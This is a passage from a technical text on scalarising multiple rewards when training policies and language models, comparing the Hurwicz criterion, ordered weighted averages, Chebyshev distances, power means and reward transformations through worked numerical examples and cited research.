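With two rewards there are no middle scores, so the criterion is an ordinary OWA with weight $1-\alpha$ on the worse score. In the four-policy example, C wins when $\alpha$ is below 3/8, and D never wins. Between 3/8 and 1/2, A and B win, although the criterion could still select a better compromise that no linear weighting selects, such as a policy scoring (4.9, 4.9). When $\alpha$ is at least 1/2, the worse score no longer gets the larger weight, and only optima of linear weighted sums can win.

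With three rewards, the criterion can select unsupported points even when $\alpha$ is above 1/2. Suppose the developer can choose among policies scoring (9, 0, 9), (9, 9, 0) and (8, 3, 3). An even mixture of the first two averages (9, 4.5, 4.5), which beats (8, 3, 3) on every reward, so no linear weighting selects (8, 3, 3). But the Hurwicz score of (8, 3, 3) is $3 + 5\alpha$, and the other two policies each score $9\alpha$, so the criterion selects (8, 3, 3) whenever $\alpha$ is below 3/4.

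Other achievable sets need much more pessimism. Suppose a model can mix three responses that score (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9), and the developer applies the criterion to the average scores. These always add up to 9. If the worst average is $s$, the best is at most $9 - 2s$, so the Hurwicz score is at most

$$\alpha(9-2s) + (1-\alpha)s = 9\alpha + (1-3\alpha)s.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1/3, the optimum has $s = 3$, its largest possible value, and all three averages are equal. When $\alpha$ is above 1/3, the optimum has $s = 0$ and the model gives the same response every time. With $m$ rewards the threshold is $1/m$, so with ten rewards any $\alpha$ above 0.1 leads to complete specialisation. Adding rewards without lowering $\alpha$ can therefore move the optimum from equal averages to complete specialisation.

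The number of middle scores also grows with the number of rewards. Policies scoring (9, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (8, 8, 8, 8, 2) have the same worst score, so for any positive $\alpha$ the criterion ranks the first higher because its best score is higher, even though it has only one good score.

### Weakly Pareto optimal, but not always Pareto optimal

Every optimum of the Hurwicz criterion is weakly Pareto optimal. Suppose $v$ is an optimum and some achievable $v'$ is strictly better on every objective. Then $v'$ has a higher best score and a higher worst score, so $H_\alpha(v') > H_\alpha(v)$, which contradicts the optimality of $v$. The argument holds for every $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$.

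An optimum may still fail to be Pareto optimal. The vectors (8, 2, 2) and (8, 2, 7) both get

$$8\alpha + 2(1-\alpha) = 2 + 6\alpha,$$

so they tie for every $\alpha$, although (8, 2, 7) is better on the third reward and equal on the others. If no other policy scores higher, an optimiser could return either.

When $0 < \alpha < 1$, a vector can tie with one that dominates it only if both have the same best and worst scores, because raising either extreme raises the total. With two rewards, neither of two vectors with the same best and worst scores can dominate the other, so every optimum is Pareto optimal. With more rewards, a unique optimum is also Pareto optimal, as it is for a weighted sum.

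### A hard problem on a convex set

Two comparisons show that, with three rewards and $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the criterion is neither concave nor convex.

| Vectors | Score of each | Midpoint | Score of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 2) and (2, 8, 2) | $2 + 6\alpha$ | (5, 5, 2) | $2 + 3\alpha$ |
| (0, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 4) | $4\alpha$ | (2, 2, 4) | $2 + 2\alpha$ |

The criterion is not concave, because the score at (5, 5, 2) is below the average of the scores at the two ends, and it is not convex either, because the score at (2, 2, 4) is above the corresponding average.

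This can trap an optimiser even when the achievable set has no dent. Suppose a model mixes two responses that score (8, 2, 2) and (2, 9, 2), and gives the second with probability $t$. The average scores are $(8-6t,\ 2+7t,\ 2)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the Hurwicz score is 5 at $t = 0$, falls to about 3.6 near $t = 0.46$, and rises to 5.5 at $t = 1$. If training starts at $t = 0.4$ and only takes steps that raise the score, it ends at $t = 0$ and misses the better policy. A linear weighted sum could not cause this, because it changes at a constant rate as $t$ increases.

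Maskin reports an earlier, related result by Milnor, who considered the requirement that if two options are both among the best, an available option halfway between them must be too. Combined with most of the other conditions, this requirement leaves only the minimum, so it excludes every positive $\alpha$.

There is a way round the difficulty, which Chassein, Goerigk and colleagues (2018), in *Approximating multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems with the OWA criterion*, present for costs. Their weight $\lambda$ is on the highest cost, which is the worst outcome, so it corresponds to $1-\alpha$. For rewards, the first step is to write the best score as a maximum over objectives:

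$$H_\alpha(v) = \max_i \Big[\alpha v_i + (1-\alpha)\min_k v_k\Big] = \max_i \min_k \big[\alpha v_i + (1-\alpha)v_k\big].$$

If we fix $i$, the rest is a minimum of weighted sums and therefore concave. So the developer can solve one problem for each objective $i$,

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise} \quad & \alpha v_i + (1-\alpha)z \\ \text{subject to} \quad & z \le v_k \text{ for every } k, \quad v \text{ achievable,} \end{aligned}$$

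and keep the solution with the highest value. Objective $i$ need not have the best score in the solution. If it doesn't, the problem underestimates that policy's Hurwicz score, but the problem for the objective that does have the best score gives the right value.

In the example with two responses, the problem for the first reward gives $t = 0$ and a value of $2 + 6\alpha$. The problem for the second gives $t = 1$ and a value of $2 + 7\alpha$, and the problem for the third has a value of 2 for any $t$. The developer keeps $t = 1$. The method also works with a KL penalty, because subtracting the same penalty in each problem keeps each one concave in the policy's probabilities. For a neural network, the method requires one training run per reward, and each run can still get stuck below the optimum because of how the scores depend on the network's parameters.

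If the choices are discrete, the separate problems may be hard. *Combinatorial optimization problems with uncertain costs and the OWA criterion* (2013) proves that finding the best route is NP-hard with three or more sets of costs, as long as the worst cost has some weight. The proof adds a set of costs that are all zero, so the lowest cost of every route is zero and only the highest cost affects the choice. With two sets of costs, the problem is easy if the lower cost has at least half the weight.

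The same thing can happen with rewards. If every policy gets full marks on an easy reward, such as one for correct formatting, the best score is a constant. Any $\alpha$ below 1 then gives the same result as maximising the worst score.

Some discrete problems are easier. *Single machine scheduling problems with uncertain parameters and the OWA criterion* (2014) uses the same decomposition to give an efficient exact algorithm for minimising the largest weighted delay when scheduling jobs with uncertain costs. For harder problems, Chassein and colleagues show that any approximation guarantee for minimising the worst cost carries over to the Hurwicz criterion. With five sets of costs and a weight of 0.1 on the worst, this improves the general guarantee from at most 50 times the optimal cost to at most 5 times.

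### Repairs

The main objection to the criterion is that it ties (8, 2, 2) with (8, 2, 7), and this can't be fixed within Hurwicz's conditions. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) shows that the conditions become inconsistent if we also require a preference for any option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. The post follows Johan Gustafsson in rejecting the merging condition, and gives every rank its own weight. This is the general OWA, which scores (8, 2, 7) above (8, 2, 2) if all the weights are positive.

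The post's argument for this rule needs a correction, because one of its conditions is too strong. The condition is that if A is as good as B, and C is as good as D, then A + C is as good as B + D. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, adding (0, 1) to each would make (1, 1) and (0, 2) equally good, which is true of an OWA only when the two weights are equal. The proof adds only options whose values put the states in the same order, so the argument works if we restrict the condition to those options.

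Giving every rank a weight doesn't mean abandoning the idea of a degree of optimism. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes Yager's measure for any OWA, which is 0 for the minimum, 0.5 for the mean and 1 for the maximum. With the weights ordered from the worst score to the best, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{k-1}{m-1}\,w_k.$$

The Hurwicz criterion has a degree of optimism of $\alpha$. An ordered weighted average with weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, from the worst score to the best, has a degree of optimism of 0.275. It gives (8, 2, 2) a value of 2.9 and (8, 2, 7) a value of 4.15, whereas the Hurwicz criterion with $\alpha = 0.275$ gives both 3.65. Because its weights fall from the worst score to the best, the function is also concave, and the developer has only one problem to solve. However, weights that fall in this order can't have a degree of optimism above 0.5.

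A smaller change is to add a multiple of the average:

$$H_\alpha(v) + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}\sum_i v_i.$$

Any positive $\varepsilon$ makes every optimum Pareto optimal, because improving any score raises the total. The extra term is linear, so the function is still neither concave nor convex when $\varepsilon$ is small, but the decomposition still works if we add the term to each separate problem. With three rewards, this is the same as giving the middle rank a small weight. *Exact algorithms for OWA-optimization in multiobjective spanning tree problems* (2009) describes a similar fix for rules based only on the largest cost, which gives the other ranks small, decreasing weights to break ties.

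A very small $\varepsilon$ breaks exact ties but has little effect otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the vector (9, 2, 2, 2, 2) beats (8, 8, 8, 8, 2) by 0.3 before we add $\varepsilon$ times the average. Their averages differ by 3.4, so $\varepsilon$ must be above about 0.09 to reverse the order. Baak and colleagues discuss the same weakness, called the "drowning effect", in rules that use only the worst outcome, and recommend putting weights on several ranks instead.

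Another repair, proposed in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance* (Jaffray and Cohen, 1980), drops the requirement that indifference be transitive. The best and worst values still dominate the comparison, but other differences can have a secondary effect. Without transitive indifference, however, there may be no single number for training to maximise.

Maskin keeps transitivity and requires the full dominance condition, but also assumes that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the differences, and that states in which all options do equally well don't affect the ranking. Two rules remain. One compares the worst scores, then the second worst if those tie, and so on, while the other starts from the best scores and works down. Both rank (8, 2, 7) above (8, 2, 2), but neither allows the trade-off between best and worst scores that $\alpha$ was meant to provide.

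## Distance to an ideal point and curved functions

No weighted sum, OWA or Hurwicz criterion selects policy D, though a developer might reasonably want its trade-off. Functions that measure how far each policy falls short of the ideal point can select any of the four policies.

### The Chebyshev function

Let $z$ be the ideal point and let the weights $\lambda_i$ be positive and add up to 1. The Chebyshev function is the largest weighted shortfall,

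$$T_\lambda(v) = \max_i \lambda_i (z_i - v_i),$$

and the developer picks the policy with the smallest value. For the four policies $z = (9, 9)$. The table gives each policy's value when the weight on the helpfulness shortfall is $\lambda$ and the weight on the harmlessness shortfall is $1-\lambda$.

| Policy | Shortfalls | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.7$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
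| A | (0, 8) | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| B | (8, 0) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| C | (5, 5) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| D | (2, 7) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Each policy is best in one column. D beats C when $7(1-\lambda) < 5\lambda$ and beats A when $2\lambda < 8(1-\lambda)$, so D is best for $\lambda$ between 7/12 and 0.8. C is best for $\lambda$ between 5/13 and 7/12.

On the chart of the two scores, vectors with the same Chebyshev value lie on a horizontal and a vertical line that meet at a corner. Vectors with a better value lie above and to the right of the corner, so they score higher than the corner on both rewards. If the corner is at a Pareto optimal point, no achievable vector lies in that region, however deep the dent around the point.

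To aim at a vector $v$, the developer makes each weight proportional to $1/(z_i - v_i)$, which gives $\lambda = 7/9$ for D. All of $v$'s weighted shortfalls are then equal, so another vector can only have a lower value if it is better on every objective. If $v$ is weakly Pareto optimal, no such vector exists, so $v$ is an optimum. The argument works only if every shortfall is positive, so Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, place $z$ slightly above the ideal point. Qiu and colleagues do the same, and prove that the policies that are optimal for some choice of positive weights are exactly the weakly Pareto optimal ones, whether or not the developer permits randomised policies.

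They also prove that, for each Pareto optimal policy, some weights make it optimal and ensure that any other optimal policy has the same scores. With the same choice of weights, a vector that ties with $v$ cannot have a larger shortfall on any objective, so if $v$ is Pareto optimal, the two vectors must be identical. A solver that returns only one optimum for each set of weights can therefore still find every trade-off.

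This solves the problem with linear weights on a flat front. In the earlier example with two actions scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), a policy that takes the second action with probability $p$ has shortfalls of $0.6(1-p)$ and $0.6p$. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two weighted shortfalls are equal, at $p = \lambda$, so a user who wants $p = 0.7$ sets $\lambda = 0.7$.

Chebyshev weights set a target ratio of shortfalls, not an exchange rate between rewards. A larger weight means a smaller target shortfall. As with an OWA of regrets, adding a constant to a reward changes nothing. But the ideal point depends even on policies that nobody chooses. At $\lambda = 0.56$, C beats D because its largest weighted shortfall is 2.8 and D's is 3.08. If the developer adds a policy scoring (10, 0), the ideal point becomes (10, 9), C's largest weighted shortfall rises to 3.36, and D wins.

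Reaching solutions in dents in the Pareto front is useful only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the Chebyshev function to evolve the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one coding benchmark, only two candidates were Pareto optimal in the early generations. By the last generation, one candidate was best on both objectives, so any sensible scalarising function would have picked it.

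### Ties and how to break them

Some Chebyshev optima are only weakly Pareto optimal. Suppose the developer adds a policy scoring (6, 2), which is less helpful than D and just as harmful. At $\lambda = 0.6$ both policies get 2.8, because the harmlessness shortfall determines both values. No other policy does better, so an optimiser could return either. Above $\lambda = 0.7$ D is the only optimum, until A overtakes it at 0.8. But the developer would need to know roughly where D lies to choose a weight in that range.

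The usual repair resembles the one for the Hurwicz criterion and adds a small multiple of the weighted sum of shortfalls:

$$\max_i \lambda_i(z_i - v_i) + \varepsilon \sum_i \lambda_i (z_i - v_i).$$

Every optimum is then Pareto optimal. The extra term also makes the square corner slightly wider, and if $\varepsilon$ is too large the function behaves like a weighted sum. In the four-policy example, no weights select D once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.74, and none select C once $\varepsilon$ is above 1.5.

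Perny and Weng (2010), in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, apply this version to agents that act over many steps. They find the ideal point by solving the problem once for each reward. They then divide each weight by the range of its reward, from the ideal value down to the lowest value that any of these single-reward solutions gives it. Changing a reward's units therefore has no effect on the choice. The final step is a linear program over the occupancy measures $\mu(s,a)$:

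$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & t + \varepsilon \sum_i \lambda_i (z_i - v_i) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & t \ge \lambda_i (z_i - v_i) \text{ for every } i, \\
& v_i = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a), \\
& \mu \ge 0 \text{ and obeys the balance rule.}
\end{aligned}$$

In tests on 100 random problems, a robot moved around a grid and collected two rewards. To make the rewards conflict, one of them, chosen at random for each move in each square, was drawn from the range 0 to 0.5 and the other from 0.5 to 1. The weighted sum usually gave a lopsided result, while the Chebyshev method always gave a balanced one. In a second set of problems, each move from the starting square also earned a bonus of 5 on one randomly chosen reward, which made every deterministic policy lopsided. The Chebyshev results were still balanced, because the linear program can return randomised policies.

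With randomised policies the Pareto front has no dent, so the experiments show only how much easier it is to get a balanced solution with a Chebyshev function than with linear weights. In a follow-up, *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013) replaced the largest shortfall with a weighted OWA of all the shortfalls and again solved the problem by linear programming.

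### Smoothing the corner

The square corner makes the function awkward for the small uphill steps of neural-network training. Only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects the next step, and that objective can change abruptly. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$S_{\lambda,\mu}(v) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i (z_i - v_i)}{\mu}\right).$$

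Here $\mu$ is the smoothing parameter, not an occupancy measure. With $m$ objectives, the smooth value is never below the Chebyshev value and exceeds it by at most $\mu \log m$. If the objectives are convex when written as costs, getting within a small error $\epsilon$ of the best Chebyshev value takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps with the smooth function and $1/\epsilon^2$ with the original Chebyshev function.

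Smoothing also breaks ties, so with positive weights every optimum is Pareto optimal. The disadvantage is that under heavy smoothing (large $\mu$), each exponential is close to a straight line, so the function ranks policies almost exactly as the weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$ does. For the four policies, the function with $\mu = 1$ still selects C at $\lambda = 0.5$ and D for $\lambda$ between about 0.56 and 0.70. With $\mu = 10$, it can select only A or B.

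Lin and colleagues prove that if the front is smooth and its curvature is bounded, the function can reach every Pareto optimal point with any $\mu$ below some threshold. Their proof compares the function with the front only near the point where they touch, so on its own it shows only that the point scores better than nearby points. Qiu and colleagues state a similar threshold for deterministic policies. With randomised policies every positive $\mu$ works, as expected, because the front has no dent.

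Lin and colleagues trained networks on six synthetic and five engineering problems to output a solution for any given weights. The smooth Chebyshev function came closest to the true front on ten of the eleven. On the rocket injector design problem, weighted sums missed 0.142 of the hypervolume, the Chebyshev function 0.027, and the smooth version 0.011. No single $\mu$ was best on all five engineering problems. *GraphAllocBench* also found the smooth version the most robust choice on strongly dented fronts. The ideal point is usually unknown in reinforcement learning, so the benchmark uses an estimate that it updates during training.

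The plain Chebyshev function can do worse than a weighted sum. When Lin and colleagues trained one network on three image tasks, the plain Chebyshev function did 5.7% worse on average than separate networks, while an equally weighted sum did 0.9% better and the smooth version 8.5% better. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trained a robot to search for objects while limiting its exposure and exploring widely. The hypervolume was 0.122 with the Chebyshev function and 0.199 with a weighted sum. With the smooth version, it rose from 0.125 at $\mu = 0.01$, close to the Chebyshev result, to 0.200 at $\mu = 10$, close to the weighted sum's.

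Their own method adjusts $\mu$ during training and reached 0.291, but most of the improvement came from the method's other components. A fixed $\mu$ of 5 with those components reached 0.290, whereas the full method without its procedure for resolving conflicts between the objectives' gradients reached only 0.187.

### Power means and weighted products

Another way to reach into a dent is to transform each score so that gains on low scores count for more, and then add up the results. Power means do this with a single setting $p$. For positive scores,

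$$M_p(v) = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i v_i^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) considers every $p$ from 1 down to minus infinity. The formula gives the ordinary mean at $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. The geometric mean ranks policies by the product of their scores.

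| Policy | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -1$ | $p = -\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4.5 | 4.12 | 3.74 | 3.11 | 2 |

D wins for $p$ between about 0.34 and 0.59, even though the function treats the two rewards alike. A and B win above that range, and C wins below it.

A small change in $p$ can therefore change the policy completely, and Kim and colleagues doubt that decision-makers can choose $p$ well in advance. They instead compute a small portfolio of policies, so that for every $p$ up to 1, at least one achieves a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the best possible power mean. Their algorithm starts at a very negative $p$, finds the best policy there, and searches for a higher $p$ up to which that policy still achieves this fraction. It repeats these steps from the new $p$ until it reaches 1. In the four-policy example,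 C alone is enough for $\alpha = 0.8$, because it does worst relative to the best policy at $p = 1$, where it scores 4 against 5. For a public health programme choosing whom to contact, three policies were enough for $\alpha = 0.6$.

A developer who cares more about one reward can add weights. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use the weighted form

$$\left(\sum_i \alpha_i v_i^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

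to train language models. They recast the problem as a distance, though not from a single ideal point. Their target is the whole set of vectors whose weighted power mean is at least some level $c$, and they look for the policy whose average rewards, less the KL penalty, come closest to it. If $c$ is the highest level that any policy can reach, the closest policy also maximises the power mean. For fixed positive weights, the formula approaches the plain minimum as $p$ falls, so the weights gradually stop mattering. Chebyshev weights don't disappear in this way, because they multiply the shortfalls themselves.

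At $p = 0$ the weighted form becomes a weighted product, $v_1^s\, v_2^{1-s}$ for two rewards. Maximising it is the same as maximising a weighted sum of logarithms, $s \log v_1 + (1-s)\log v_2$.

| Policy | Weighted sum of logarithms | Wins for $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| B | $2.20 - 2.20s$ | below 0.37 |
| C | $1.39$ | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| D | $0.69 + 1.25s$ | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| A | $2.20s$ | above 0.73 |

Taking logarithms has turned the dented front into one that bulges outwards, so an ordinary weighted sum can reach all four policies.

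A practical advantage of weighted products is that the units of each reward don't matter, because doubling one reward multiplies every policy's product by the same factor. But the zero point can change which policy wins. If the developer adds 10 to every score, the product is 209 for A and B, 204 for D and 196 for C, so C no longer wins under equal weights. Negative scores also have no logarithm. Since the zero point of a learned reward model is arbitrary, the developer has to fix it before taking a product.

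### Transformations built for reward models

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, fix the zero point with a reference response. They call a response good on some objective if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the standard recipe for reward models, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the response's reward and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's. They train on the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

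$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

If raters' judgements on different objectives are independent for a given prompt and response, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the response is good on every objective. Summing their logarithms therefore acts like a logical "and". The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by the $1/\beta$ power of its probability of being good on every objective, then renormalized. With $\beta = 1$, sampling from this policy is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the responses judged good on every objective.

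In their example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first objective and 99% on the second. The raw rewards have the same total for both responses, so training on the plain sum would not favour either. Under the transformed sum, the first response has a 0.81 chance of being good on both objectives and the second about 0.45, so training at $\beta = 1$ favours the first by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also reduces the incentive to improve responses that are already good. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's probability by 10 under the raw reward, but only by 1.01 under the transformed one.

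The curve is almost a straight line of slope 1 well below the reference and flattens out above it. Whether the transformed sum reaches a compromise therefore depends on the reference. Here are the four score vectors, treated as rewards for single responses, with the same reference for both objectives:

| Reference | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 5 | −4.04 | −2.63 | −3.18 |
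| 10 | −10.31 | −12.00 | −11.05 |

With a reference of 10, all the scores lie below it, so the function is close to a plain sum and A and B win again. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they use an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt, so most of that model's responses start on the straighter part of the curve.

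Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics instead. The Inada conditions describe a person's satisfaction from consuming a good. More is always better, each extra unit adds less than the one before, an extra unit adds almost nothing when the person has a great deal, and it adds an enormous amount when the person has almost none. Their transformation of a reward $r$ has a threshold $\tau$ for an acceptable score, a slope $b$ below it and a curvature $\eta$ above it:

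$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} & \text{if } r > \tau,\\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

At $\eta = 1$ the upper part becomes $\log(r - \tau + 1)$. The lower part violates the last Inada condition because its slope stays at $b$ however low the score. When $b$ is above 1, the function still has a kink at the threshold, where losses begin to count for more than gains. With $\tau = 3$, $b = 2$ and $\eta = 1$ for both rewards, policy C gets 1.39, D gets −0.39, and A and B each get −2.05. With $\tau = 10$, every score is on the straight part, so A and B rank highest.

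Maura-Rivero and colleagues transform only the harmlessness reward in their main experiments. Both teams report that their transformations produce better language models than plain sums do. Both transform each response's rewards before averaging, so choosing at random between A and B can't replace C.

### How curvature limits the reach of a function

Each of these transformed sums has the form $w_1 u(v_1) + w_2 u(v_2)$, where $u$ rises ever more slowly. How deep a dent it can reach depends on how strongly $u$ bends. Suppose the front is a smooth curve $v_2 = h(v_1)$ that falls with steepness $k$ at some point, and the developer chooses the weights so that the function's level curve touches the front there. Taking the second derivative of the weighted sum along the front shows that the point beats its neighbours if

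$$h'' < k\,R(v_1) + k^2 R(v_2), \qquad R = -\frac{u''}{u'}.$$

In a dent, $h''$ is positive. The function's level curve has to bend more sharply than the front does.

| Function | Bend $R$ |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $0$ |
| Weighted product | $1/v$ |
| Power mean | $(1-p)/v$ |
| Log-sigmoid | $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ |
| Smooth Chebyshev | $\lambda_i/\mu$ |

For example, suppose the two scores multiply to 16 at every point on a front. The front's dent bends as much as the level curves of a product, so an equally weighted product gives every point the same value, and any other weighted product selects an end. A power mean with negative $p$ bends more, and with suitable weights it can select any single point. The log-sigmoid's bend never exceeds 1, so it cannot select points inside dents that curve too sharply, whatever reference the developer chooses.

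The same limit applies to lists of policies. Suppose C scored only (2.5, 2.5). It would still be Pareto optimal, and the Chebyshev function with equal weights would select it because its value, 3.25, is lower than D's 3.5. No weighted product would select C, because B or D would have a higher product whatever the weights. But a power mean with $p = -2$ and a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness would select C, giving it 2.5 and D 2.21.

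*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that level curves with a sharp corner can touch a front of any shape, but uses a weighted product as its objective. The product's level curves are rounded, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Distances from the ideal point can also vary in curvature. As *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) notes, the weighted sum and the Chebyshev function are the two ends of one family. With an exponent $q$, it is

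$$\left(\sum_i \big(\lambda_i (z_i - v_i)\big)^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this ranks policies as a weighted sum does, and as $q$ grows it approaches the Chebyshev function. With the original four policies, some weights select D once $q$ is above about 1.3, and some select C once it is above about 1.6, so squared distance ($q = 2$) can select either. A developer who doesn't know how deep the dents are can't calculate the necessary $q$, $p$ or $\mu$ in advance.

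## From formula to training signal

A scalarising function takes one vector of objective scores, but a policy produces many responses, each with its own scores. The developer can apply the function to each response's scores and average the results, or average the scores first and apply the function to the averages. The order makes no difference for a linear weighted sum, but it can change which policy is best for other functions.

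### Combine first or average first

If the function is the minimum, we can compare C with a policy that gives an A-like response half the time and a B-like response the other half.

| Policy | Average scores | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | (5, 5) | 5 | 1 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The mixture is better if the developer averages before combining, but C is better if the developer combines first, because every response from the mixture scores 1 on at least one reward function.

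Hayes and colleagues call averaging the rewards before combining them "scalarised expected returns", and combining them before averaging "expected scalarised returns". The right choice depends on whether the user cares about the average outcome or each individual one. A commuter with a flexible employer can be late on some days and early on others, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. A patient who will have a treatment only once also cares about a single outcome. Many language model users are in the same position as the patient, since they see one response and don't benefit from a good balance across other people's responses.

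For a concave function $f$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(v)] \le f(\mathbb{E}[v]),$$

so a policy can look balanced on average although none of its responses is. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine first for this reason. In their example, one policy yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always yields slightly less than 0.5 on both objectives. The geometric mean of the first policy's averages is 0.5, but the geometric mean of each of its outcomes is 0. For a convex function, such as the better of two scores, the inequality is reversed. The mixture of A and B then gets 9 if the developer combines first and only 5 if the developer averages first.

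### Scoring each response

If the developer combines the reward functions' scores for each response before averaging over responses, the combined score is an ordinary reward, and an algorithm built for one reward can use it without modification. The average of this reward is linear in the response probabilities, so no mixture of responses can beat the best single response, which is C when the combined score is the minimum.

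The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty still holds when the combined score replaces the weighted sum. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%, and $\beta = 1$. Training on the minimum raises C to 81%, leaving 11% for D and 4% each for A and B. Training on the equally weighted sum lowered C to 12%.

Two training algorithms are common for language models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the mean reward of its group of responses instead. Both calculate an advantage $A$, which is positive if a response did better than expected. Let $\rho$ be the policy's current probability for a token, divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. In the notation of Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, both algorithms then take steps that raise

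$$\min\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon_-,\, 1+\epsilon_+)\,A\},$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. If $A$ is positive, raising the token's probability beyond the upper limit brings no further gain, which discourages large changes from a single batch. Nothing in this step depends on how the developer calculated the reward.

Xiong and Singh object that this approach is expensive, because the developer has to retrain the policy whenever the function or its settings change.

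### Tasks with several steps

As in the worse-of-two example, a non-linear score of the total reward isn't the sum of the scores for each step, so the best next action can depend on what the agent has already collected. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that buys desserts for a household whose members have different tastes. To treat them fairly, the assistant needs to know who got their favourite last week.

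Welfare Q-Learning estimates a vector of future rewards for each action, adds the rewards collected so far, and picks the action whose total has the highest combined score. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimal score in every case. The proof uses a problem in which each step gives one item to one of several users, and the score is the geometric mean of the users' totals. Finding the best policy is then the same as finding the best division of indivisible goods, which is this hard to approximate. If the developer instead averages each user's total before taking the geometric mean, the best randomised policy can be computed efficiently.

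Averaging first causes a different problem for algorithms that choose each action from local value estimates. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate it with a spacecraft that delivers goods to another planet and returns. Each leg has three possible routes:

| Route | Outward: success, average time | Return: success, average time |
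|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The user wants the shortest average time with at least an 88% chance of completing both legs. Among deterministic policies, the best one goes out directly and returns indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 on average. But the algorithm evaluates the return leg on its own. It chooses the direct return because that route is faster than the indirect one and its 90% chance of success meets the threshold. Only the indirect route outward then keeps the overall chance above 88%. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 on average, so it isn't Pareto optimal.

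Keeping track of past rewards doesn't help. To choose the return route, the agent would need to know how often the outward leg fails, but the rewards it has collected come only from a leg that succeeded. Combining first would avoid the inconsistency, but every trip would then have to meet the threshold, so the agent would have to take the indirect route both ways, at a cost of 22.

If randomised policies are acceptable, the agent can teleport out and return indirectly 65% of the time, and take the indirect route both ways otherwise. This succeeds 90.25% of the time with an average travel time of 13.2, which beats the best deterministic policy on both objectives. Vamplew and colleagues also suggest policy search, which adjusts the whole policy based on its overall results. For a language model that acts over several turns, a simple way to combine the rewards first is to give one combined score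 at the end of the episode. PPO and GRPO can use this score, but it doesn't show which turn was responsible for the result.

### Scoring the averages

To average first with a concave function, the developer can write the function as a minimum of weighted sums,

$$f(v) = \min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

and look for the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible. (Some functions also need a constant added to each sum.) For fixed weights, the problem is ordinary training on a weighted sum. The developer can therefore alternate between two steps: choose the weights that give the current policy the lowest sum, then train on those weights.

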